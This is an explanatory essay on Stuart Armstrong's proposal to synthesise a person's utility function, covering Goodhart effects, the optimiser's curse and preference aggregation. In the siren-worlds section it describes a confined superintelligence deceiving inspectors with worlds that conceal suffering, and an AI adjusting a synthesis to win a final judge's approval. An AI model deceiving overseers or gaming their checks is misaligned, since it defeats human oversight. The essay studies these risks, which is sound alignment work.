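# Protecting a synthesised human utility function against extreme optimisation

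## From partial human judgements to one utility function

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want. In one family of proposals, designers would give the system a utility function for a person, which is a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. People don't have such a rule in their heads, so a designer has to build it from their separate, narrow judgements, some of which conflict. These judgements come from ordinary life, but a system that maximises the finished function may be able to bring about situations that nobody has ever judged. The function will rank those situations too, and may rank them badly.

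Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, published a proposal of this kind in 2019 as version 0.9 of a research agenda. He put the chance of reaching a safe AI by this route at 10% or a little more, and the chance that some of the ideas would help other approaches at 95%. He writes U_H for the synthesised utility function of a human H. He calls it "synthesised" because it is constructed by a synthesis procedure, a set of rules that extend, weigh and combine the person's judgements. He does not claim that U_H already existed and was waiting to be discovered.

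### Utility and expected utility

A utility function ranks gambles between outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves. Suppose it gives outcomes A, B and C the numbers 10, 8 and 4. Then B for certain is better than a coin toss between A and C, because the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7. The expected utility of an action is the sum of each possible outcome's probability times its utility, and an expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest sum.

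Frank Ramsey in 1926 and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944 devised formal tools that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, represent the strength of preferences on an interval scale. Celsius and Fahrenheit are familiar examples of such scales. They have different zeros and degree sizes, but the larger of two temperature differences is the same on both. Similarly, multiplying a utility function by three and adding five changes none of the choices based on it. This freedom is harmless with one function but becomes a problem when somebody wants to add two of them.

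Human preferences are very far from having the form of a utility function, but Armstrong gives practical reasons for putting them into it. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay a penny for each swap, can end up with what they started with and less money. An agent that can rewrite itself has a motive to remove such circles. In a Future of Life Institute interview, *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he argued that this pressure pushes any set of preferences towards a utility function, and that people will feel it too as they gain control over their own minds. He would rather synthesise something stable at the outset than let unstable preferences settle into a form that nobody chose. He adds that designers can move a utility function from one agent or situation to another more easily than other kinds of goal.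 He says only that utility functions "seem" more stable, and the premise has critics. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), for example, objects that some values may have no common measure.

### Why behaviour cannot settle what a person prefers

The obvious way to learn someone's preferences is to watch what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning does this with an algorithm that observes behaviour and infers the reward function (here, roughly a utility function) behind it. The algorithm needs an assumption about how competently the person pursues their rewards.

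Nadia, an invented person, arrives late for work every morning. Three possible explanations predict the same behaviour: she wants to be punctual but plans badly, she wants to be late and plans well, or she has no preference and acts from habit.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised this. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a "planner", a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy (a complete rule for what to do in every state). The pair fits the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem, which is almost trivial, is that any reward function fits π when paired with the planner that returns π for every reward function. More observation does not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows π perfectly. They also use an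 earlier result, which implies that whatever an agent does in this state of ignorance, its shortfall in reward will be at least half of the worst possible under some reward function that it cannot rule out.

Scientists usually escape from this sort of bind by preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits. The surprising part of the paper is that simplicity fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. Any pair that fits also generates π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π itself. Three absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

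- a planner that ignores its input and always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that greedily takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person in fact does;
- a planner that greedily takes the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person in fact does.

Worse, if we reverse the sign of both the reward and the planner in the pair that a sensible observer would accept, the new pair fits equally well and needs a program of about the same length. We therefore cannot use a preference for simplicity to distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite.

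These results hold for programming languages in which a few basic operations are short to write, which seems a fair condition. It is only a conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the absurd ones. The argument for it is that a sensible pair has to encode the size of every human bias, including details such as why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. This is plausible, but the overall conclusion barely depends on it, because the sign reversal already shows that simplicity can't identify the sensible pair.

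An observer must therefore add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that observation cannot supply. People plainly share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want and where others go wrong. Developers of today's chatbots mostly avoid the problem. They train models on people's comparisons between answers, and according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in practice they aim for performance on specific skills and do not measure calibration to specific values.

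### The procedure

Armstrong's normative assumption is that a person's preferences are found in the small mental models they use to imagine how things might go and to label some versions better than others. His basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison a person makes within such a model by varying one thing and holding the rest fixed. In the interview he gave the example of someone going to the cinema who would like a friend to come along. The model contains the film, the person, and whether the friend is there. Almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting the comparison.

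The theorem about behaviour does not apply to mental models, because they are internal. But using them requires finding what represents "I" and "rich" in a human brain. Armstrong would do this empirically, by checking whether an internal variable helps to predict what it supposedly stands for in the world. He told the Future of Life Institute that this half of the project matters most, although people tend to have strong opinions about the other half, which is combining the partial judgements.

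At any moment a person entertains only a few mental models. The procedure fills in the rest with one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions that keep the person close to their present state of mind. The questions are limited in this way because a long briefing can create the preference it was meant to find, and because a questioner who will later maximise the answers has a motive to steer them. Each answer yields a comparison and a weight for how strongly the person holds it relative to their other comparisons. Questions about heaven or conscious plants are allowed, but their answers get less weight.

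To turn partial preferences into a full ranking, the procedure groups similar ones and extends each group to all possible situations. Each extended preference still covers a narrow subject. For example, a fear of being mugged becomes an aversion to violence and theft in every possible world, but implies nothing about music. When a concept loses its clear meaning outside its usual setting, Armstrong uses its connotations instead. "Natural" has no clear meaning in a world of engineered organisms, but people who use the word generally have healthy, traditional and non-polluting things in mind, and those ideas are easier to apply there.

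Armstrong first wrote that standard machine learning should be able to extend these partial judgements. A reader objected that nobody knows how to extend even "positive conscious experience" to arbitrary physical systems. Armstrong agreed that machine learning can't do this yet, but placed the difficulty in the earlier work of connecting symbols to the world. Either way, this is the weakest part of the construction, because the extension determines the value U_H assigns to every situation too far from ordinary life for a person's judgements to be reliable.

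Once each group has become a function uᵢ over all situations s, the procedure puts the functions on a common scale (normalisation) and adds them by weight:

U_H(s) = w₁u₁(s) + w₂u₂(s) + w₃u₃(s) + …

Armstrong expects that summing the preferences will resolve most conflicts, since two preferences are rarely exact opposites and some compromise usually scores well on both. He regards preferences about the person's own identity, such as wanting to believe only what is true, as fragile, so by default he combines them differently to keep any of them from losing too much.

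People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have, such as "I want to be more generous." In the procedure, these raise or lower the weights of lower-level preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes sorting the judgements by level, aggregating them from the top down, and updating the procedure after each level. A higher-level preference does not automatically override a lower-level one. For example, a vague wish to conform to some moral theory need not outweigh a strong love for a particular person. Some meta-preferences concern the synthesis itself, such as a preference that simple preferences should count for more. How to handle those that refer to themselves remains unsolved. A common example is that many people, when a machine tells them what they really want, will reject the answer because it came from a machine.

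### Three judgements and a wish

Nadia is choosing a job. One-step hypotheticals bring out three partial preferences: a large salary rather than a modest one (weight 6), seeing her friends most evenings rather than seldom (weight 5), and work she understands rather than work done by rote (weight 3). Each extended function runs from 0 at the worse end of the comparison to 1 at the better end. She also has a meta-preference to care less about money.

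| Job | Salary | Friends | Understanding | Weighted sum | With friendship rescaled | With money at weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 7.9 | 6.5 |
| School | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Small firm | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10.0 | 7.6 | 8.8 |

The small firm, the compromise that Armstrong predicts, scores highest in the first sum. If her meta-preference lowers the weight of money by 2, the firm still scores highest, and the school moves ahead of the bank.

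The column for rescaled friendship shows a problem: the choice of scale can change the result. Suppose a designer sets the top of the friendship scale at spending every waking hour with friends. The gap that Nadia had in mind, between seldom and most evenings, now covers only 0.4 of the scale. Friendship therefore contributes as if its weight were 2, and the bank scores higher, although none of her judgements has changed. Armstrong leaves open whether to normalise by some general principle or by asking about trade-offs directly ("would you take a third less pay to see your friends twice a week?"). Asking directly ties the scale to something she actually thinks, at least within the range of the question.

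Armstrong's worked example, *Full toy model for preference learning*, has a robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. Its judgements are slightly inconsistent. For cubes, it prefers the right bin to the floor with weight 12, the floor to the wrong bin with weight 12, and the right bin to the wrong bin with weight 20, where consistency would require 24. The procedure places the two bins at equal distances above and below the floor in utility, then finds the distance that best fits the judgements. A least-squares fit that weights each squared error by the judgement's weight gives 10.46, between the 10 and the 12 that the separate judgements imply. For eggs, the corresponding weights are 9, 9 and 17, and the fit gives 8.60. The robot also has a weak meta-preference for treating cubes and eggs symmetrically, which lowers each cube weight by 1 and raises each egg weight by 1. The same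 fit then gives about 9.84 for cubes and 9.22 for eggs.

The model also gives an egg positive value at some positions on the conveyor belt, which makes no sense. This artefact arises because the robot dislikes seeing an egg move along the belt towards the exit but has no judgement that compares an egg on the belt with an egg anywhere else, so the procedure gives both categories the same average by default. In the story, a second meta-preference, that only the bins should matter, happens to delete the whole term. Armstrong wrote the robot's judgements himself and assumed that machine learning would sort signal from noise, so the example shows that the steps fit together, but not whether they would work on a person.

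### What selection does to an estimate

A proxy is a function that a system maximises in place of the one we want it to maximise. U_H looks like a proxy, though it takes some care to say what a constructed function could be a proxy for. Even a very good proxy becomes unreliable under strong selection, and the simplest case of this doesn't require unusual situations.

Suppose that every available option is equally good, and that the estimate of each option's value has a random, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Although each estimate is unbiased, the highest one overstates its option's value on average, because that option ranks first only by having the most positive error. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer’s Curse*. In their illustration, which the entry *Optimizer’s curse* reproduces, three options each have a true value of 0, and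 the highest of their estimates is 0.85 on average.

The figure grows with the size of the search. For 100 options, *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives an expected gap of 5.015 between the highest and lowest draws. Because the normal curve is symmetric, the expected highest draw is half that distance above the mean, about 2.5. For larger searches, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the formula (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, where n is the number of options. The result is 2.50 for 100 options and 4.87 for a million. For ten billion, the simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* give about 6.45. Under these assumptions, making the search ten thousand times larger less than doubles the exaggeration.

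The repair is to treat an estimate as evidence and combine it with a prior, a view held beforehand about how good options tend to be. Suppose that true values vary around an average μ with standard deviation τ, and that errors have standard deviation σ. The corrected estimate for an option with raw estimate x is

μ + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (x − μ).

When all options are equally good, τ is 0, every estimate shrinks to μ, and the exaggeration disappears. When τ and σ are both 1 and μ is 0, estimates shrink by half. The best-looking of a million options then has a raw estimate of about 6.9 and a corrected one of 3.4, which matches its true value on average. The correction works for the winner as well as for any other option because it already takes into account the estimate that made it win. It can also change which option wins. With the same prior, a familiar option with an estimate of 2 and an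 error (σ) of 0.5 shrinks to 1.6, while an exotic one with an estimate of 3 and an error of 2 shrinks to 0.6.

Shrinking removes the bias from the forecast, but it does not recover all the value lost to noise. The option with the highest true value among those million would be worth 4.9. Shrinking also needs the right prior. A designer who believed that τ was 3 when it was 1 would shrink 6.9 only to 6.2, and would still expect far too much.

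Random error is one way a proxy can diverge from its goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. It distinguishes four kinds, including regressional, causal and adversarial effects. The regressional effect is the one just described, in which selecting for the proxy also selects for the noise in it. For example, the tallest basketball player is seldom the best. In the causal effect, the optimiser's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a builder puts up so many windmills on a windy site that they slow the wind. The adversarial effect requires a second agent with its own goals. The standard example, possibly a legend, is the colonial bounty on dead cobras in India, which led people to breed cobras.

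The remaining kind is the extremal effect, in which selection pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. A wind gauge, for example, reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. There may be little sign of this in the data beforehand, as Nadia's salary shows. Let x be her pay on the scale from the table, and suppose its real benefit to her is x − 0.1x². Between 0 and 1, the straight line y = x differs from this by at most 0.1, which is easily lost in the noise of her answers. At x = 10, the line gives 10, but the real benefit is zero.

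## What it means for constructed values to go wrong

In each of these examples, the proxy stands for something that exists independently of it. The wind has a speed whatever the gauge reads, and Nadia's pay does her a certain amount of good whatever number a designer gives it. U_H is a harder case because Armstrong defines it as the synthesis of a person's preferences, including those the person would use to judge an outcome a disaster. If maximising U_H had terrible results, it is hard to see what standard would make them terrible, since any complaint the person made would express a preference that should already be in U_H.

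Moral realists think that some things are good or bad whatever anyone prefers, so they can say that U_H goes wrong when it departs from the moral facts. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also allows for a standard beyond preferences, since it argues against treating preferences as normatively basic. Armstrong wants an account of going wrong that doesn't depend on either view. He points out that theories that posit a single correct utility function offer no effective method for finding it, and he thinks it would be highly dangerous to build a system on the assumption that one exists.

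### Standards that do not fit inside the synthesis

Using all of a person's preferences gives Armstrong's construction some protection. The procedure might extrapolate someone's preferences about autonomy, pain and personal growth so badly that together they favour killing everyone. But the person also has a strong and very general preference against killing everyone, which pulls the synthesis away from that result. This protects only against disasters that the person has a preference about, and only if that preference outweighs the badly extrapolated ones.

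His answer to the puzzle is that some of our standards concern the synthesis as a whole and don't fit the format of a partial preference. He calls these global meta-preferences. For example, some people argue that incoherent preferences do us little harm. If that is true, a procedure can safely follow the details of a person's judgements more closely. A designer could enter this as a meta-preference for following those details more closely, but that would drop the condition that the argument is sound. The procedure weighs how strongly people hold their judgements, and it would be very hard to make it check an argument as well.

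Another example is Nick Bostrom's imagined future of "mindless outsourcers", in which people hand over more and more of their thinking to algorithms until nothing remains of them. Each step might satisfy the preferences of the person who took it. Armstrong is not sure that ordinary preferences about identity would rule this out, so he wants a separate check that humanity doesn't vanish while its preferences are being satisfied.

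Armstrong would use such standards sparingly. Designers would write down a few criteria and then test U_H against them, or have an AI do so during the synthesis. He also thinks a Last Judge, a final check with the power to reject the result, is a sensible precaution when an error would do more harm than perfection would do good. Designers could discover standards they hadn't known they had by running the synthesis in complicated toy environments. However, the person whose preferences are at stake may not share the designers' standards. Armstrong thinks designers may inevitably override people to some extent, because most people have never thought about preference synthesis, but he wants designers to notice when they are doing it.

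This answers the puzzle as he posed it. U_H can fail by a person's own standards because some of those standards never went into it. But the answer relies on people's judgements about an abstract procedure, which are probably less reliable than their judgements about salaries and friends. Charlie Steiner observes in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* that people often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if anyone implemented them. Steiner was criticising the use of such statements inside the synthesis. Using them as a veto is safer, since a mistaken veto only causes delay, whereas a system would go on to maximise a mistaken instruction.

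### An adequate function

Judging whether constructed values have gone wrong also requires a standard for success. Armstrong asks only that U_H be adequate. A more ambitious designer might let people reflect for a very long time and adopt whatever values they ended up with. According to Rohin Shah's summary of the interview in the Alignment Newsletter, Armstrong worries that long reflection would favour simple and elegant values and lose something that really matters.

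Armstrong says plainly in the agenda that a bigoted or selfish person will have a bigoted or selfish U_H. The procedure corrects mistakes of fact. If someone wants to date a particular person because they expect it to make them happy and respected, the procedure records the wishes for happiness and respect, and the AI would steer them away if the expectation were false. The procedure does not correct people's morals, so a cruel U_H for a cruel person would not be a malfunction. Armstrong suggests removing people's wishes to harm others when many U_Hs are combined into one, but he leaves that step out of the agenda.

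More than one U_H can be adequate. The construction involves many arbitrary choices, and Armstrong hopes that every reasonable way of making them leads to a U_H that avoids disaster. Designers could test this without knowing which version was best. The construction would have failed if a small and equally defensible change to the procedure turned a tolerable future into a terrible one.

A constructed utility function can fit a person's judgements closely and still go wrong when it is maximised. Suppose the function ranks a million futures exactly as the person would after careful thought, except that it puts one dreadful future at the top. It fits very well by almost any statistical measure, but a system that maximises it will bring about the dreadful future. The function's adequacy therefore depends on which futures it would select.

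### Siren worlds and the Last Judge

It is doubtful that anyone could check those futures, for a reason Armstrong gave in an earlier thought experiment. Suppose people have confined an evil superintelligence so tightly that it can only design future worlds, each with a plan for bringing it about, and show them to inspectors. If the inspectors approve a world, the plan works exactly as described. The AI can do harm only through its choice of worlds, so it offers a siren world, which looks irresistible but conceals immense suffering.

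Even if the inspectors are very thorough, their values, their ways of following up a first impression, and any tests they can devise are much simpler than an entire future universe. That leaves a lot of room for horrors that the tests miss. Armstrong imagines a world that at first looks strange and slightly wrong, but where closer study brings what feel like deep insights into goodness and resolves each doubt as it comes up.

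Any siren world that an evil AI could design is also a possible world, so an unconstrained search for worlds that pass inspection could find it even with no evil AI involved.

A search for the highest score selects the world that is best at passing the tests, which Armstrong calls a marketing world. Good worlds may outnumber siren worlds, since it is easier to be happy than to fake happiness, and concealment needs extra machinery, but that would help only if the search picked at random among the worlds that pass. Armstrong compares two superintelligences, one of which looks after happy, independent people whom it does not compel, while the other controls puppets that can appear to feel anything. If a human observer scores both populations on a scale known in advance, the puppets will probably win, because their controller can devote everything to the score. Further tests don't change this,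 because the search then selects the world that is best at passing those tests too.

A Last Judge is one more set of tests, so it becomes less reliable the more anyone searches for syntheses that pass it. Suppose, for illustration, that a judge wrongly approves 1% of bad syntheses. If the designers adjust the procedure and try again after each rejection, and a hundred attempts in a row are bad in unrelated ways, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An AI that adjusted the synthesis to win approval would search far more efficiently than these designers.

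Even a judge who is consulted only once may share U_H's mistakes. The procedure extends concepts by their connotations, and those concepts may have the same connotations for the judge. If smiles count as a sign of contentment for both, a world of people wired to smile could rank first under U_H and also look fine to the judge. A judge who thinks differently from the person would help, but would also be more likely to reject things the person really wants.

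### Hellworlds that nobody can describe

A siren world has faults that a judge would condemn if someone pointed them out. A world whose faults nobody could point out would be worse. *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* (Armstrong, 2019) defines a hellworld as a world of very low value by our own standards, such as one containing huge numbers of tortured simulations. Armstrong first argues that some hellworlds must be indescribable. Only a finite number of things can be described to us, and fewer still without fundamentally changing our values. Nothing suggests that all the worlds beyond this limit are good.

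The point about changing our values matters for the same reason Armstrong keeps his hypothetical questions short. In the discussion of the post, one participant asked whether anyone could imagine sitting through a ten-year lecture without their values changing.

He then argues that even an indescribable hellworld could be summarised. Suppose a trustworthy AI is telling us about the world. Our values are underdefined and changeable, so we need some procedure to establish what they are before we can call that world bad. The AI could then tell us roughly which value the world violates and which part of the procedure produced that value. If no such account were possible, even in outline, it would be hard to say in what sense the world violated *our* values, since they come from us.

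One commenter offered bad art as a counterexample, since he can tell that a piece is bad without being able to explain why in formal language. But he can still see that the piece is bad, and an indescribable hellworld would prevent that. Another commenter posed a better challenge by imagining a pain worse than any ever felt, occurring only in animals and in people who cannot speak or remember it, so that everything would look normal. Someone replied that he had just described it, which is true, but describing a possibility is much easier than finding out whether it is real. Another participant suggested checking for large amounts of suffering, and was told that this may be impossible if a superintelligence has hidden it.

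Steiner argues that doubt about whether a world is bad limits how hellish it can be, because a preference that can never influence someone's choices is weak. This is plausible for the person's own life, but much less plausible when the victims are other beings, whose pain does not depend on whether the person could ever learn of it.

*Can there be an indescribable hellworld?* shows that an honest AI can explain why a world conflicts with the values that a procedure produces, but the puzzle about U_H concerns a fault in the procedure itself. If the procedure has extended "pain" so badly that the torture of simulated minds counts for nothing, an AI that consults only U_H has no violation to report. Armstrong's closing suggestion is more useful here, because the AI would list the plausible ways of formalising our values and say which of them make this world a hellworld. A single formalisation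 that extended "pain" properly would be enough to reveal the problem. Both approaches require a trustworthy AI, and Armstrong is very sceptical that anyone will get one. He thinks that if we could, we would probably have solved the whole problem of friendly AI already.

### Whether a poor approximation is good enough

In practice, nobody could compute U_H exactly, because its definition involves millions of answers to questions that nobody has asked. A real AI would maximise an approximation, V_H, which is a proxy for U_H in the ordinary sense. Armstrong expects the two functions to differ greatly by many formal measures, but argues that maximising V_H would still avoid terrible outcomes.

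In his example, an AI knows that people prefer to avoid pain, and that human relationships are sometimes painful. It might therefore put an end to all meaningful human contact. But we can see that most people's partial preferences don't favour total loneliness, and if this is clear to us, it will be clear to a very intelligent AI. Laid out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. U_H gives terrible outcomes a low rank.
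2. If maximising V_H would lead to a terrible outcome, people could recognise that outcome as incompatible with a proper synthesis of their preferences.
3. A very intelligent AI can recognise any such incompatibility that people can.
4. An AI that recognises the incompatibility will avoid the outcome.

Armstrong argues for the second and third premises, but warns that arguments of this type need care. A reader of the agenda objected to the unstated fourth premise. As the reader understood the proposal, a separate algorithm produces the utility function and feeds it into the AI. In that case, the AI's intelligence is no evidence that the algorithm works. The AI may understand that people would hate total loneliness and still bring it about because V_H ranks it first.

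Armstrong replied that the passage was about the value of approximating the ideal. The AI's task would be to approximate the defined synthesis, so anything it learned about what the definition implies would improve V_H. The reader accepted that this made sense if the ideal synthesis is a good definition of human preferences, but asked how to tell an AI to optimise for what an ideal synthesis would produce. Armstrong proposed giving the AI a way to connect human symbols to the world, a definition of what we want, and a list of valid ways to approximate it. The reader also questioned the first premise, asking why we should trust the ideal synthesis. Armstrong pointed to the rest of the agenda, especially its part on avoiding disasters, and said that both questions needed more research.

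This reply works only if the AI treats V_H as its current best estimate of U_H, because an AI that simply maximises a finished V_H has no reason to correct it. An AI that treats V_H as an estimate must be able to represent "what this person's synthesis would rank highly" in something close to human concepts. In comments on the agenda, Steiner questioned whether anyone knows how to achieve this, or even what matching human concepts would mean for an AI much more intelligent than us. Shah agreed with that criticism in the Alignment Newsletter. He also doubted that finding a utility function which an AI can safely optimise is either necessary or sufficient for alignment.

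The second premise is in some tension with Armstrong's discussion, elsewhere in the agenda, of other methods of learning values. He warns there that if designers fix every problem they can think of, the remaining problems are likely to be ones they couldn't predict. People can also examine a failure and approve it, as in siren worlds. The premise is more believable if "could recognise" means "would recognise after a complete and honest explanation", which is the kind of recognition his hellworlds argument supports. The AI would then have to predict our verdict on an explanation nobody had given us, so the argument would rely even more on the fourth premise.

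Armstrong's conclusion is also stronger than his premises support. He says a world in which an AI maximises V_H will rank highly according to U_H, but avoiding every recognisable catastrophe would only show that the world is not terrible. It could still be drab and lack most of what people care about.

### Goodhart effects without true values

V_H can be a proxy for U_H, but that does not settle what U_H could be a proxy for. Another reader of the agenda argued that it could not be a proxy for anything. On this view, humans considered as clusters of atoms have no preferences until someone describes them with a coarser model, and once designers have chosen a model and a learning procedure, there are no further "actual preferences" to check the result against. Armstrong replied that this was one reason he talks about synthesising U_H rather than learning it.

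In the series of posts *Reducing Goodhart*, Steiner builds on this view to explain what can still go wrong. In his example, one observer infers that a reluctant addict wants heroin, while another infers that the addict doesn't want it but has a compulsion. They can agree on every fact about the addict's behaviour and brain, because they differ only in how they model a person. Steiner thinks both models may be acceptable, and that we need not treat them as rival guesses about one true set of values.

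He therefore redefines the Goodhart effect. In the usual account, which he calls "Absolute Goodhart", optimisation drives a proxy away from a person's true values. In his "Relative Goodhart" account, making the world extremely good under one interpretation of a person's values often makes it bad under others.

Nadia's wish to see her friends most evenings shows the difference. One synthesis might extend it to "time spent in her friends' company", and another to "time that her friends freely choose to spend with her". The two agree on the bank, the school and the small firm, since none of these jobs affects whether her friends come willingly. Now suppose a powerful system prevents her friends from ever leaving. This future is excellent under the first reading and dreadful under the second. We can call the result a Goodhart effect without claiming that either reading was the true one all along.

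The two pictures lead to the same conclusion on easy problems. If trainers reward dolphins for each piece of litter they bring in, the dolphins may learn to tear litter into smaller pieces. Every reasonable interpretation of the trainers' wishes counts this as a failure, so we can safely speak of what they "really" wanted. The pictures differ over the behaviour of an AI that learns values. Steiner names several faults such an AI could have. It might model people in a way that their own meta-preferences reject. Nadia, for example, would surely reject an interpretation of her preferences on which captive friends are as good as willing ones. The AI might also settle a disagreement between models in a way that people dislike, or push the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. Steiner thinks there is no hidden paradise in the strange regions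 where all the interpretations disagree, and that the breakdown of preferences there is itself bad.

A second answer to Armstrong's puzzle is that maximising U_H goes wrong when the result is terrible according to other plausible syntheses. A plausible synthesis is any utility function from a procedure that respects the available judgements about as well as its rivals do. The restriction to plausible syntheses is needed because almost any future is terrible on some interpretation that nobody would take seriously. This answer fits well with Armstrong's suggestion of listing the formalisations that make a world a hellworld.

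A commenter on Steiner's posts thought he had made too much of the absence of true values. The commenter compared Goodhart's law to an impossibility result, which is stronger when it holds even under generous assumptions. If aiming at the right values is dangerous even when they exist, the problem is at least as hard when they don't. This seems correct about the danger, but it doesn't tell designers what to do when two models of a person fit equally well.

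Steiner's account is also circular, which he acknowledges but considers acceptable. He judges an AI's model of people partly by their preferences about how to be modelled, but the AI needs a model to infer those preferences. A poor initial model could therefore lead the AI to infer meta-preferences that approve of that same model. His list of unsolved problems includes how to elicit higher-order preferences and how simple an AI's starting point can safely be.

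## How optimisation exploits values combined from separate judgements

Two readings of Nadia's wish for company gave the same verdict on every job she was considering but different verdicts on captive friends. Combining several values into one function leaves more room for such differences, because the designer must also decide how the values trade off against each other. Everyday judgements settle those trade-offs only for everyday amounts. A powerful optimiser moves far outside that range, where the best option depends mainly on the designer's choices.

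### Rules that agree at ordinary amounts

Suppose that a person cares about comfort, friendship and knowledge, in amounts x₁, x₂ and x₃, with weights 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. One family of rules for combining them is

U = (0.40x₁^r + 0.35x₂^r + 0.25x₃^r)^(1/r).

The number r controls how well a lot of one good makes up for a lack of another. When r is 1, the rule is a weighted sum, so enough comfort makes up for having no friends. As r falls, shortages become harder to make up for. The formula is undefined at r = 0, but as r approaches 0 it approaches the product x₁^0.40 × x₂^0.35 × x₃^0.25, which is zero whenever one good is entirely missing.

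If the person has 10 units of each good, every rule gives U = 10. Small changes from there also have the same effect under every rule, because U rises with each good at a rate equal to that good's weight, whatever r is. A little more comfort is worth 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6 times as much as the same amount of extra knowledge. An interviewer who asks only about small changes from this position can learn the weights but not r.

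Now suppose an optimiser has 300 units to divide among the three goods. The best division depends heavily on r:

| r | Comfort | Friendship | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 139 | 107 | 54 |
| 0 (limit) | 120 | 105 | 75 |
| −1 | 110 | 103 | 87 |

When r is below 1, the best amount of each good is proportional to its weight raised to the power 1/(1 − r). At r = 0.5 the power is 2, so the amounts are in the ratio 0.16 to 0.1225 to 0.0625. At r = 1, a unit of comfort adds more to U than a unit of friendship or knowledge, so those two goods get nothing. A designer who chooses the weighted sum for its simplicity therefore also chooses a life without friends or knowledge, which has no value under the rules with r at 0 or below.

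Better questions would narrow the choice of r. Suppose the interviewer offers 14 units of comfort, 10 of friendship and 6 of knowledge instead of 10 of each. The weighted sum scores the offer at 10.6, an improvement, while the rule with r = −1 scores it at 9.5, a loss. If the person refuses, the weighted sum is wrong. Milder offers are less informative. For 12, 10 and 8 units, the four rules in the table give scores between 10.04 and 10.30, so all four predict that the person will accept. Even a perfect estimate of r for amounts between 6 and 14 would apply only to that range. Someone might trade comfort for knowledge freely at 10 units but have no use for the 200th unit of comfort.

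Armstrong's procedure adds the person's values by weight, but this leaves the choice of r open, because it adds functions uᵢ of the situation, which can have any shape. If each uᵢ is linear in its good, the sum behaves like r = 1. If each is a square root, the best division is the one for r = 0.5, and if each is a logarithm, it is the one for r = 0. Extending each partial preference to all situations therefore involves the same choice of r.

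Errors that appear only at extremes are hard to catch in testing. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) examines proxies that rank most answers correctly but reverse the order of the best ones. A language model trained on such a proxy may look acceptable while it stays close to its starting point, but its win rate collapses as training takes it further away. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) compares two proxies with the same largest error, 0.9, in a model small enough to calculate exactly. When the error favours poor answers that are initially rare, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 under stronger optimisation. When the error favours an answer that is already common, the true reward falls from the start. Testers would notice the error in the common answer at once, but could easily mistake the early gains in the first case for success. Both papers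 study a single reward function, but a synthesis with the wrong r has the same kind of error, since it works well until the amounts become large.

### Comparisons without intensities

The example assumed that the interviewer could at least learn the weights. People who train chatbots usually record which of two answers a person preferred, but not how strongly. They then fit the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring a to b is e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)). Under this model, consistent choices indicate a large difference in utility. This works for one person whose utilities are fixed and who makes random mistakes, given enough repeated comparisons.

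Fitting a model to people's choices can fail when those choices depend on something the model leaves out. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this "hidden context". In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from wealthy families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility by reading about the grant and the other 20% gain 20. The average gain is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving the grant out, so the chatbot learns to mention it less.

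Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with hidden context, the fitted function ranks options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the probability that people prefer it to another option drawn at random. This ranking matches the ranking by average utility if the hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option. Otherwise the two can differ, even when a majority favours the option with the higher average utility in every pair. They also prove that replacing the Bradley–Terry model would not solve the problem, because no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

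Hidden context includes differences between people, as well as one person's changing circumstances and separate objectives. Suppose Nadia slightly prefers a quiet evening at home on four days out of five, and badly needs company on the fifth. A function fitted to her comparisons without a record of the day will rank staying at home higher, even if company is worth more to her on average. Armstrong's procedure has some defence against this because it uses the strength of each preference, and the impossibility proof covers only data without strengths. The defence depends on how accurately the person reports those strengths.

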